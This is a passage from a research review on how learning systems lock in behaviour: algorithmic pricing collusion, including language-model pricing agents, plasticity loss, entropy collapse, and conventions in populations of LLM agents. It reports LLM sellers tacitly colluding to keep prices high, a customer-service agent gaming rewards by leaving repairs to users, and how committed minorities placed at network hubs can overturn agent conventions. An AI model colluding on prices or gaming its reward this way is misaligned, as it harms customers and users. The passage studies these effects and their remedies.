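A forced price cut disturbs the sellers' behaviour but leaves costs, demand, the discount factor and the number of sellers unchanged, so it is not a reversal test. It can show that high prices are stable under those conditions, but not how much the conditions would have to change to end them. The algorithms' strategies also stay fixed during the test, so it cannot show whether further learning would undo them.

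Lock-in also requires that the same conditions once produced different behaviour. In this market, pairs of untrained sellers nearly always learn to charge high prices, so present conditions are enough to explain those prices. History affects the details, such as the exact price and whether the sellers hold one price or alternate between several.

### Do the algorithms punish price cuts?

Calvano and colleagues interpret the price drop as a punishment that deters undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and confirmed the drop and the return. They then forced one seller to raise its price for a period. In 960 pairs, the other seller cut its price, much as it did after an undercut, and prices then returned in the same way.

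In 914 of the pairs, every possible starting point leads to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices return after any disturbance. When the researchers filled the tables with random numbers instead, prices still returned in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14.

The researchers also paired each trained algorithm with a scripted seller that kept its price high until the algorithm undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the algorithms had undercut this seller. An algorithm that had learned a general rule about punishment should have avoided doing so.

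Even so, a price drop after every disturbance can make undercutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period cut did not pay in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best long-term plan they calculated against each partner, with the partner's strategy frozen, earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the learned strategy. Such a plan can earn more even if its first cut loses money, because the seller does not go back to its old strategy afterwards.

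Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each seller's strategy was the best reply to the other's, and that the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to which deviations each study allows. They also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still earned 10.4 per cent more. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests their shorter training accounts for only part of the gap.

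### When theory predicts high prices

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2023) studies which outcomes learning can reach. In the main example, sellers choose how much to produce, and lower total output raises the price. They use actor-critic learning, as in the earlier runs of the resource game, with updates that shrink over time. Possnig shows that the sellers' long-run behaviour follows a differential equation. Learning reaches a stable resting point of this equation with positive probability and does not settle on an unstable one.

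What the algorithms learn depends on what they observe. If they observe only the last price, they can learn the competitive outcome, as long as a seller's best output does not change too much when its rival's output changes. Possnig constructs a richer signal with two values. With this signal, the competitive outcome becomes unstable even though the market is unchanged. For some profit functions, a collusive outcome is stable, in which the sellers produce little under one value of the signal and a lot under the other. Simulated sellers that started near the competitive outcome moved towards the collusive one.

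An experimenter could test for reversal by giving the sellers the richer signal until they collude, then removing it and letting them keep learning. The sellers could no longer use the signal to time their punishments, so if prices stayed high, something else would have to be keeping them high.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) studies Q-learners that explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose all estimates start at zero and, by chance, every seller charges the same high price throughout the exploration period. The estimate for that price grows while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, the sellers keep charging the high price and never discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

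Chica and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in has a positive probability. The same argument applies to any price that yields a profit, including the competitive one, so chance events during exploration can determine whether the same market ends up with high or low prices. The proof gives only a lower bound on the probability, which is at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers and 15 prices, so it doesn't establish how often lock-in happens this way.

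### Unfinished exploration and slow learning

These results support the common objection that prices stay high only because the algorithms stop exploring too soon. In Calvano's main experiment, the sellers explored widely, trying each price in each state at random about 20 times on average. But during many of those trials the other seller was also choosing largely at random, so the resulting estimates may poorly reflect its final strategy.

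The best evidence against this objection comes from the runs in which the algorithms lacked memory or patience. Those algorithms also stopped exploring, yet they charged roughly competitive prices. If the end of exploration were enough to keep prices high, prices should have been high in those runs too.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted learners charged competitive prices if they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. They attribute high prices among such learners to the alternatives the algorithms fail to evaluate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains high prices, without any punishment, from much simpler programs that estimate demand and then choose the price that looks best.

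High prices do not always last. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two sellers estimate demand from past data. They repeatedly drift up to collusive prices, then cut them back to the competitive level. Someone who observed only one high-price period could mistake it for a stable outcome.

Another objection is that learning takes too long to matter in practice. At a typical setting, Calvano's algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle. By 2018 the average product on Amazon reportedly changed price every ten minutes, and at that rate 850,000 periods would take 16 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that companies can train them in simulation before using them. Training in simulation helps less than this suggests, because algorithms trained with one rival cooperate poorly with another, but language models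 don't need such training.

### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, in almost the same market. Each agent received up to 100 periods of past prices and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods, which would take about two days if prices changed every ten minutes. The researchers found similar results with newer models.

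Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents charged more when told not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when told that lower prices attract more buyers. The researchers also restarted some runs from an earlier point, replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had in the original run. The network's weights did not change during these runs, so the agents' notes helped to keep prices high.

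In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
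| A patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers in patience, data and type of algorithm made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Each row describes a market that had these sellers from the beginning, so the results suggest how to prevent high prices, but not whether the same changes would end high prices that already exist.

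Less is known about sellers that learn with neural networks instead of tables. Updating a network's estimate for one price also changes its estimates for similar prices, so the seller could learn about undercutting from fewer trials. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether such sellers learn real punishment.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available by mid-2017. For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price records but did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price.

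Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (price minus costs). The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from its headquarters' adoption, since a decision for a whole chain depends less on local conditions.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the pricing software had only helped stations to estimate demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Possnig cites an increase of 28 per cent, a figure taken from the 2020 version of the study.

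The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. One would expect this delay if the algorithms were gradually learning to keep prices high, but managers could also have spent the year adjusting the software's settings.

The study cannot show which algorithms the stations used or whether those algorithms learned from experience. Chica and colleagues point out that one supplier may design the software for several competing firms, so its design choices could raise prices even if the algorithms have not learned to collude.

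The study also cannot show lock-in, because it compares margins before and after stations adopted the software. Testing for lock-in would require pairs of stations that later stopped using it. If their margins stayed higher than those of similar stations that had never used the software, the higher prices would have persisted after their original cause was gone.

### Attempts to bring prices down

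Authorities have limited legal means of intervening. Chica and colleagues explain that US law generally requires an agreement between firms. These algorithms reach high prices without one. Researchers have instead tested changes to the market or to the algorithms.

Pairing a trained pricing algorithm with a new rival lowers prices sharply, at least for a time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the trained algorithms from learning further and paired them with rivals from other training runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues let the re-paired algorithms continue learning, without exploration. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

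When Calvano and colleagues also switched exploration back on, the original profit gain returned. Forced exploration is therefore not a dependable remedy. It helped the technology users leave a bad regime, but here it helped the sellers coordinate again at their customers' expense.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) reports that high prices disappeared when algorithms met unfamiliar rivals and did not return with further iterations. When the algorithms were limited to simpler strategies, they could not adapt so closely to one partner, and collusion carried over to new rivals. Banning complicated strategies could therefore make high prices harder to disrupt.

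Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell moderately when Q-learners faced more rivals from the start, to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In another experiment, they let one seller enter and leave at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average, and the gain fell below 60 per cent. This is their closest experiment to changing a condition and restoring it, but they report an average over the whole market, which does not show whether prices after the seller left differed from those before it arrived.

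One low-priced seller may not be enough to bring a trained agent's price down to the competitive level. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), the experimenters permanently fixed the price of one of two trained agents just above the competitive level. The other agent lowered its price, but not enough to avoid losing most of its market share.

Garra tested three measures on language-model agents that ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. A **warning** told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market. A **penalty** reduced their profits when prices stayed high. The agents were not told the formula. A **new competitor** chose random prices close to the old competitive level. The table gives the results for the instructions that had led to the highest prices.

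| Measure | Average price | Competitive price in that market | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random competitor | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect is ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price itself. Seven runs per measure are enough only for a rough ranking. Each measure was in place from the first period, so the experiment tested whether the measures could prevent high prices, not whether they could reverse them.

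Online marketplaces could also make undercutting more rewarding by giving cheaper sellers more prominence, a proposal by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest that Keppo and colleagues mention. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome. It also raises the questions of whether regulators should restrict which algorithms sellers may use and how they could enforce such a rule.

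No full reversal test of a pricing market appears to have been published. Calvano's market would suit one, because sellers that start untrained charge close to the competitive price at a discount factor of 0.35 and much more at 0.95. An experimenter could raise the discount factor from 0.35 to 0.95 and then lower it to 0.35 again, with the sellers learning throughout. The high prices would be locked in if these sellers still charged them at 0.35, where new sellers do not.

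As in the resource game, the sellers would have to keep exploring throughout the test. A seller that has stopped exploring and earns 0.32 per period at a discount factor of 0.95 values its current price at 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4. Suppose its old estimate for undercutting is 6.0. A penalty that reduces its profit to 0.28 lowers the value of the current price toward 5.6, and the seller tries undercutting once that value falls below 6.0. But if a new platform rule makes undercutting worth 7 and leaves the current profit at 0.32, the seller keeps its price, because its estimate for undercutting stays at 6.0 until it tries it.

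## Networks that lose the ability to relearn

A neural network can fail to change even when it has all the information it needs, whereas a pricing algorithm that never tries undercutting keeps its price because it lacks information. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost *plasticity* if further training improves it less than the same training would improve a newly initialised network. The fresh-learner test makes this comparison.

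### Learning too much from early experience

Many algorithms store an agent's past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can make an agent's network overfit to its first experiences, matching their details so closely that it learns badly from later ones. They call this the primacy bias.

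The problem starts when the buffer is nearly empty and every update draws on the same few experiences. An agent that overfits to them acts poorly and collects poor data, which makes recovery harder. Older experiences also get used more in total. If an agent makes one update per step and samples uniformly from everything it has stored, then after a million steps it has used an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

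In the main experiment, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that normally makes one update per step. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so the researchers also tried nine updates per step, and this agent performed poorly too. They then gave its stored data to a new network, which quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the old network was the obstacle. In another task, a failing agent had reached its goal in about 2 per cent of attempts but did not learn from these successes.

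Their remedy is to reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives average scores over the middle half of results, with each method at its best settings.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 |

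Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled SAC's score. However, performance drops suddenly after each reset. In a task where the agent already did well, it needed a few thousand steps to recover and gained nothing lasting. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the benefit depends strongly on the interval between resets.

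The same paper describes a repeat of the experiment with excessive early training, in which varying the training images (data augmentation) helped agents recover afterwards. The overfitting that Nikishin and colleagues had called "unrecoverable" therefore seems to be so only in training without data augmentation.

Resets work quickly because the new layers can learn from the replay buffer, and emptying it made performance much worse. But when an agent's earlier conditions have just returned, the buffer is full of experience from the period in between, and the reset network may learn the same strategy from it again.

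Old evidence can slow a change even without damage to a network. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that counts how often its environment rewards completing a task and how often it rewards following a rule of conduct, then chooses each in proportion to its count. If the environment has rewarded the rule in 900 of 1,000 cases, the agent needs 800 more cases that reward only the task before it breaks the rule more often than it follows it. After 9,000 of 10,000 cases, it needs 8,000 more. An agent that remembers only the last 100 cases switches after about 45.

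In this model the persistence is desirable because it protects good conduct against later training that rewards only results. But the protection is partial. After 200 task-only cases, the agent that had 1,000 earlier cases already breaks the rule a quarter of the time, up from a tenth.

### Units that fall silent

A network can also lose plasticity gradually over long training. Each of its units adds up weighted inputs and passes on an output. In many networks, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no training signal, so it keeps outputting zero. The weights of other units may keep growing, and large weights take longer to adjust. An update of 0.1, for example, changes a weight of 1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 1%. The active units also become more alike, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to combine into a new strategy.

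In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO, the algorithm the farming agents used. They changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, the ant walked well until the first change and did worse after each later change.

The decline occurred even when friction stayed constant. In 30 runs of 50 million steps each, average performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant.

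Loss of plasticity need not look like lock-in. The ant lost the ability to walk at all, rather than keeping an old way of walking. Loss of plasticity causes lock-in only if an agent keeps its current strategy but can no longer learn another. This might have happened to Hamon's farmers, which trained for about a billion steps, but only a comparison with new agents could show it.

Dohare and colleagues tried two main remedies. L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduced the decline but made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. *Continual backpropagation* reinitialises a few of the least-used units at a time. In an image-recognition test, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does, unlike a full reset. When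 continual backpropagation was combined with a little L2 regularisation, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

Dohare and colleagues write that standard networks lose their diversity "gradually and irreversibly". They applied their remedies from the start of training, so the experiments show that added randomness can prevent the loss, but not that it can restore a network that has already collapsed.

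### Damaged network or too little exploration?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) warned that an agent may stop improving either because its network cannot learn or because the agent no longer explores, and that these causes are easy to confuse. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the ant experiment may be an example of this confusion.

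The ant's policy chooses a preferred movement and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), which training also adjusts. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the training signal grows at least in proportion to 1/σ as the noise shrinks, and the curvature of the learning objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the curvature becomes about 100 times as large, and a previously safe learning rate overshoots.

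The researchers repeated the ant experiment with 100 random starts and recorded σ. Rewards collapsed when σ did, and the remedies that had worked best also kept σ higher. They then ran standard PPO without any remedy but made σ follow the path it had taken under L2 regularisation, and the rewards were about the same as with L2.

When they switched the noise off for the final evaluation, continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues had found to be the best method, scored 20 per cent below both of these methods. Lowering the learning rate in step with σ² prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. Stable training alone was therefore not enough for the ant to adapt.

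In a second experiment, they trained a robot arm to reach targets, then locked its base joint and continued training. Resetting σ to its original value of 1 let the arm solve the changed task within 100 rounds of training in simulation. On a real arm, the policy trained with this reset averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, while policies trained with entropy bonuses of three strengths, including zero, scored about −0.01. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so the scores give little indication of how much results vary between runs.

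Resetting σ left all the network's other weights unchanged, so those weights had not prevented relearning. However, Grieco and colleagues studied only PPO with this kind of noise. Too little exploration also cannot explain Nikishin's result, in which a new network succeeded using the failing agent's own data.

Researchers still do not agree on an explanation for plasticity loss. *AltNet* calls the precise cause unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causes and a remedy that reweights training samples. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) classify more than 50 remedies and find that general regularisation often works better than methods designed for reinforcement learning.

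Remedies can also interfere with one another. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three control tasks with added noise. Resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest conditions, unstable value estimates replaced gradual plasticity loss as the main problem.

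### Policies that become too certain

Language models similarly explore less when developers train them by reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Researchers usually measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it almost always picks the same one.

Training raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, so the model tries alternatives less often. A method it uses once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 1.6 per cent of batches of 16 attempts, and when the method does not appear, it cannot earn a reward, however good it is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps through this feedback loop.

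*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance R and entropy H fits the formula

R = b − ae^H,

where a and b are constants for a given model. Performance can then rise no higher than b − a, which it reaches when entropy is zero.

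Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that this ceiling does not always hold. They trained a mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, and the model scored higher on a competition test than the model trained without the bonus. A fixed bonus is hard to set because a small one has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly.

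Part of the problem is that PPO and related methods limit each update. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, an option with a probability of 0.5 can rise to about 0.6 in one round, but an option at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. The rare option needs more than 20 rounds to reach 0.5, even if the model samples it and receives a reward every time. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent, and entropy no longer collapsed. Another approach restricts updates on words that are both already likely and well rewarded. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports that this gave average gains of 2.0 per cent for a smaller model and 6.4 per cent for a larger one.

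In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to rescue a run after it had collapsed. Their agent answers research questions by searching the web and examining images, with up to 75 turns of tool use. An early choice of what to search for can determine all the later steps, so a small loss of variety in single decisions can remove whole lines of investigation.

Each training step used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions. When entropy fell sharply and rewards stopped rising, the researchers restarted from the copy saved at step 20, added a stronger entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and by step 25 the agent answered 42.3 per cent of validation questions correctly, more than the original run achieved.

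The researchers made two changes at once in a single run, so the result cannot show how much the bonus contributed. They also discarded the collapsed policy and continued from an earlier one. To test whether collapse is reversible, they would have to add the bonus to the collapsed policy itself. Going back also wastes time-consuming work, since generating the attempts for one step took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

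### Poor questions and ignored answers

An agent can keep exploring and still learn little if it does not use what it finds. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that must ask for missing information, for example to diagnose a patient, and get a reward only for the final result.

An agent can get stuck asking uninformative questions and ignoring useful answers, because each weakness reduces the training signal that would correct the other. Zou and colleagues call this *information self-locking*. Suppose an agent asks which medicines a patient takes and gets a useful answer. If it ignores the answer, the diagnosis does not improve, so training does not reinforce the question. If it asks only uninformative questions, it gets no useful answers to practise using.

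In the experiments, the agents' rewards rose during training, but their questions became no more informative. To find out why, the researchers kept the agents' questions the same but let a stronger model or a fixed rule interpret the answers. Question quality then correlated much more strongly with reward than when the agents interpreted the answers themselves.

Before training, replacing every patient's answer with "unknown" lowered the agent's score on the medical task from 41.25 to 30.5. After training, it lowered the score only from 61 to 55.5. The trained agent did better overall but depended less on what the patient told it and stuck more consistently to its first judgement.

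The formal account uses two quantities. I measures how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, as the rise in its confidence in the true answer. C adds up every increase in the agent's own confidence in the true answer. When both are small, one update with learning rate η can raise them by at most

increase in I ≤ ηαC

increase in C ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C),

apart from much smaller terms. Here α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the problem. Weak use of answers limits how fast questions can improve, and both weaknesses limit how fast the use of answers can improve.

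If these limits allow growth of 1 per cent per update, an agent that starts with both quantities at 0.01 needs at least 230 updates to reach 0.1, and one that starts at 0.001 needs at least 460. The theorem therefore establishes a minimum delay but does not show that the agent is trapped permanently. It also assumes that an agent's average progress in one turn is limited by its present ability to use answers, which excludes rare questions whose answers are so clear that even a weak agent would benefit.

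The remedy, AReW, labels each step as helpful or unhelpful. A question is helpful if it brings out new information, and a belief update is helpful if it increases confidence in the correct answer. AReW shifts credit from unhelpful steps to helpful ones within an attempt and leaves the final reward unchanged. In an attempt with two helpful and four unhelpful steps, each helpful step gains half a unit of credit and each unhelpful one loses a quarter.

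Applying AReW to both questions and beliefs raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3 to 80.3 on one task of guessing a user's preferences, from 50.5 to 61.3 on medical diagnosis, and from 21.3 to 42.3 on the harder of two troubleshooting tasks. Across all tasks and variants, AReW outperformed ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons.

In theory, the labels help as long as they are right more than half the time, weighted by their importance. When the researchers reversed 10 per cent of labels at random, the preference score fell from 80.3 to 40. It was 65 with 20 per cent reversed and 30.3 with half reversed, where the labels carry no information. This unevenness suggests large variation between runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. Creating the belief labels also requires the correct answer during training.

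A test with customer-service agents comes closer to path dependence. The agent could repair a phone problem with its own tools or tell the user what to do. Under ordinary training, it used its own tools less and increasingly left repairs to the user, which brought early rewards. It then struggled with problems that only its own tools could solve. After 70 steps, its average reward was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for an agent trained with AReW.

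None of these experiments changed the conditions and then restored them. Zou and colleagues used AReW from the start of training, so it is unknown whether it would get an agent that had already learned to ignore answers to use them again.

### Resetting one agent among many

Researchers have studied plasticity mostly in single agents. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) reports few applications to coordination between agents. It also points out that a team may overfit to its early ways of coordinating, a risk that single agents do not face.

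Results are mixed. In *MEAL* (2025), teams of agents repeated a sequence of ten tasks for more than ten billion steps. Their ability to learn declined and more units became inactive, but the loss was notably smaller than in earlier studies of single agents. The paper suggests that separate output layers for each task may have protected the shared part of the network.

*Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found many dormant units in cooperating agents with simple networks but few in agents whose networks had a memory of recent steps. Resetting the agents with memory made no significant difference when they reused their data only lightly. In a simulation of drones that provide emergency communications, *PRIME* (2026) reports that which units were dormant differed by 5 to 18 per cent between agents on the same team, so a measurement from one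 agent is a poor guide to when the whole team needs a reset.

Resetting an agent restores its ability to learn, but what it learns depends on what the other agents do. In the technology example and the resource game, a reset agent would probably return to the group's behaviour, because an agent does not benefit from changing alone in either. No published study appears to have tested this by resetting one agent while the others kept the regime that the experimenter wanted to end.

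Resetting every agent removes all the old policies at once, but the new agents could still settle on the same regime, particularly if they inherit the old replay buffers. An experimenter could extend the fresh-learner test by also resetting only part of the group, such as half. The smallest reset that restores the earlier behaviour would show how many agents have to relearn at the same time.

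## Groups of language-model agents

A language model's output depends on the weights it learned in training and on its context, the text it receives with each request. Its behaviour can therefore change while its weights stay the same. A language-model agent can pick up a new habit from a record of recent events in its context, from notes that a program saves and adds to later contexts, or from further training.

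The language-model sellers in the pricing experiments changed through records and notes, which do not alter a model's weights. An operator can delete a record or note, and an agent then behaves as it did without it. The agents in information self-locking changed through further training, which does alter the weights, so developers have to train the model again or restore an older copy to undo the change.

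### How a convention forms

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether a group of agents can settle on a convention that nobody chose for it. It used the naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt contains its last five interactions and does not mention a wider group. The weights stay fixed, so everything an agent learns is in this record.

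In the main experiments, 24 agents chose from ten letters. Agents rarely matched at first. Then one letter became slightly more common, more agents recorded successes with it, and the group settled on it. Groups running on three of the four models agreed on a letter by round 15, while those running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The convention persists after every record of how it began is gone. After five more interactions, an agent's prompt contains none of the earlier ones, but the record is full of the same name again because its partners kept choosing it.

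A new agent would probably adopt the convention almost immediately. In tests of Llama 3.1, agents repeated their first choice 99.4 per cent of the time when it matched their partner's and switched names 97.3 per cent of the time when it did not. Clearing one agent's record would therefore have little effect on the convention. It would end if every agent's record were cleared at once, although the group might then settle on the same name again.

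### A bias that appears only in the group

When the list contained only the letters M and Q, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty record chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Llama 3 groups also settled on M every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so in 26 of 40 runs, but chance could explain that difference from an even split.

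The bias comes from how agents respond to mixed records. Llama 3.1 agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, 56 per cent of choices were M, and each success with M made agents more likely to choose it later. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "strong convention" for the name that groups tend to reach and "weak convention" for the other.

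Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They first measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible record of past interactions. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 such records. They then used these probabilities to simulate agents without running the language model each time.

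Across four models and eleven word pairs, interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create a preference where there was none. For example, Llama agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Chance mattered less as groups grew. Above a certain size (from 2 agents to about 10,000), every group that reached agreement chose the strong convention.

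These groups all started with empty records, so their results do not show whether history matters in large groups. Flint and colleagues also derived a mean-field model, which shows that in many cases both conventions are stable. In those cases, a large new group always reaches the strong convention, but a large group that already uses the weak one keeps it.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

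To test how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on M or Q. They then had some agents, called *committed* agents, always choose the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model and group size | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
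| Llama 3, 48 agents | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, the figure was 25 per cent. The rows are not fully comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions. The other groups had 30 rounds to switch, and smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

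These figures are the thresholds of a reversal test in which the condition is the number of agents committed to each convention. A Llama 3 group that uses Q switches to M when one agent is committed to M, and a group that uses M switches to Q when six agents are committed to Q. With no committed agents, either convention lasts, so a temporary committed minority should be able to lock in a change.

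Llama 3.1 groups should behave differently. They abandoned Q even without committed agents, so a group that ten committed agents had pushed to Q should return to M once those agents left. Flint Ashery and colleagues never withdrew the committed agents, so neither prediction has been tested in this game.

### Networks and well-connected agents

In most real systems, agents interact with some partners far more than with others. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, communities are strongly hierarchical. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) therefore placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the choice tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted. The next table gives the median share of committed agents, placed at random, that was enough to overturn a convention, leaving out conventions that collapsed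 without any committed agents.

| Model | Strong convention, anyone can meet | Weak convention, anyone can meet | Strong convention, four fixed partners | Weak convention, four fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

Fixed partners usually made conventions easier to overturn, perhaps because small clusters could switch first. Llama's strong conventions were an exception.

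The position of the committed agents mattered more. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share was 3 per cent when committed agents occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections. An attacker, or an operator who wanted to restore an old convention, would therefore target the hubs.

Some cases were far from the medians. In 15 combinations of model, words, network and placement, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In 27 others, at least 95 per cent of the group had to be committed. In seven of these the figure was 100 per cent, so no minority could change the convention within the time simulated. Passaro and colleagues kept the committed agents in the group throughout.

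### Adding agents and taking them away again

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested what happens when conditions change back. Their agents choose between two opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs". At each step, one agent sees a list of the others' current opinions and states its own. The agents have no memory of earlier steps and their weights never change, so the list is the only trace of the past.

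Let m be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A nearly always fitted the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h))),

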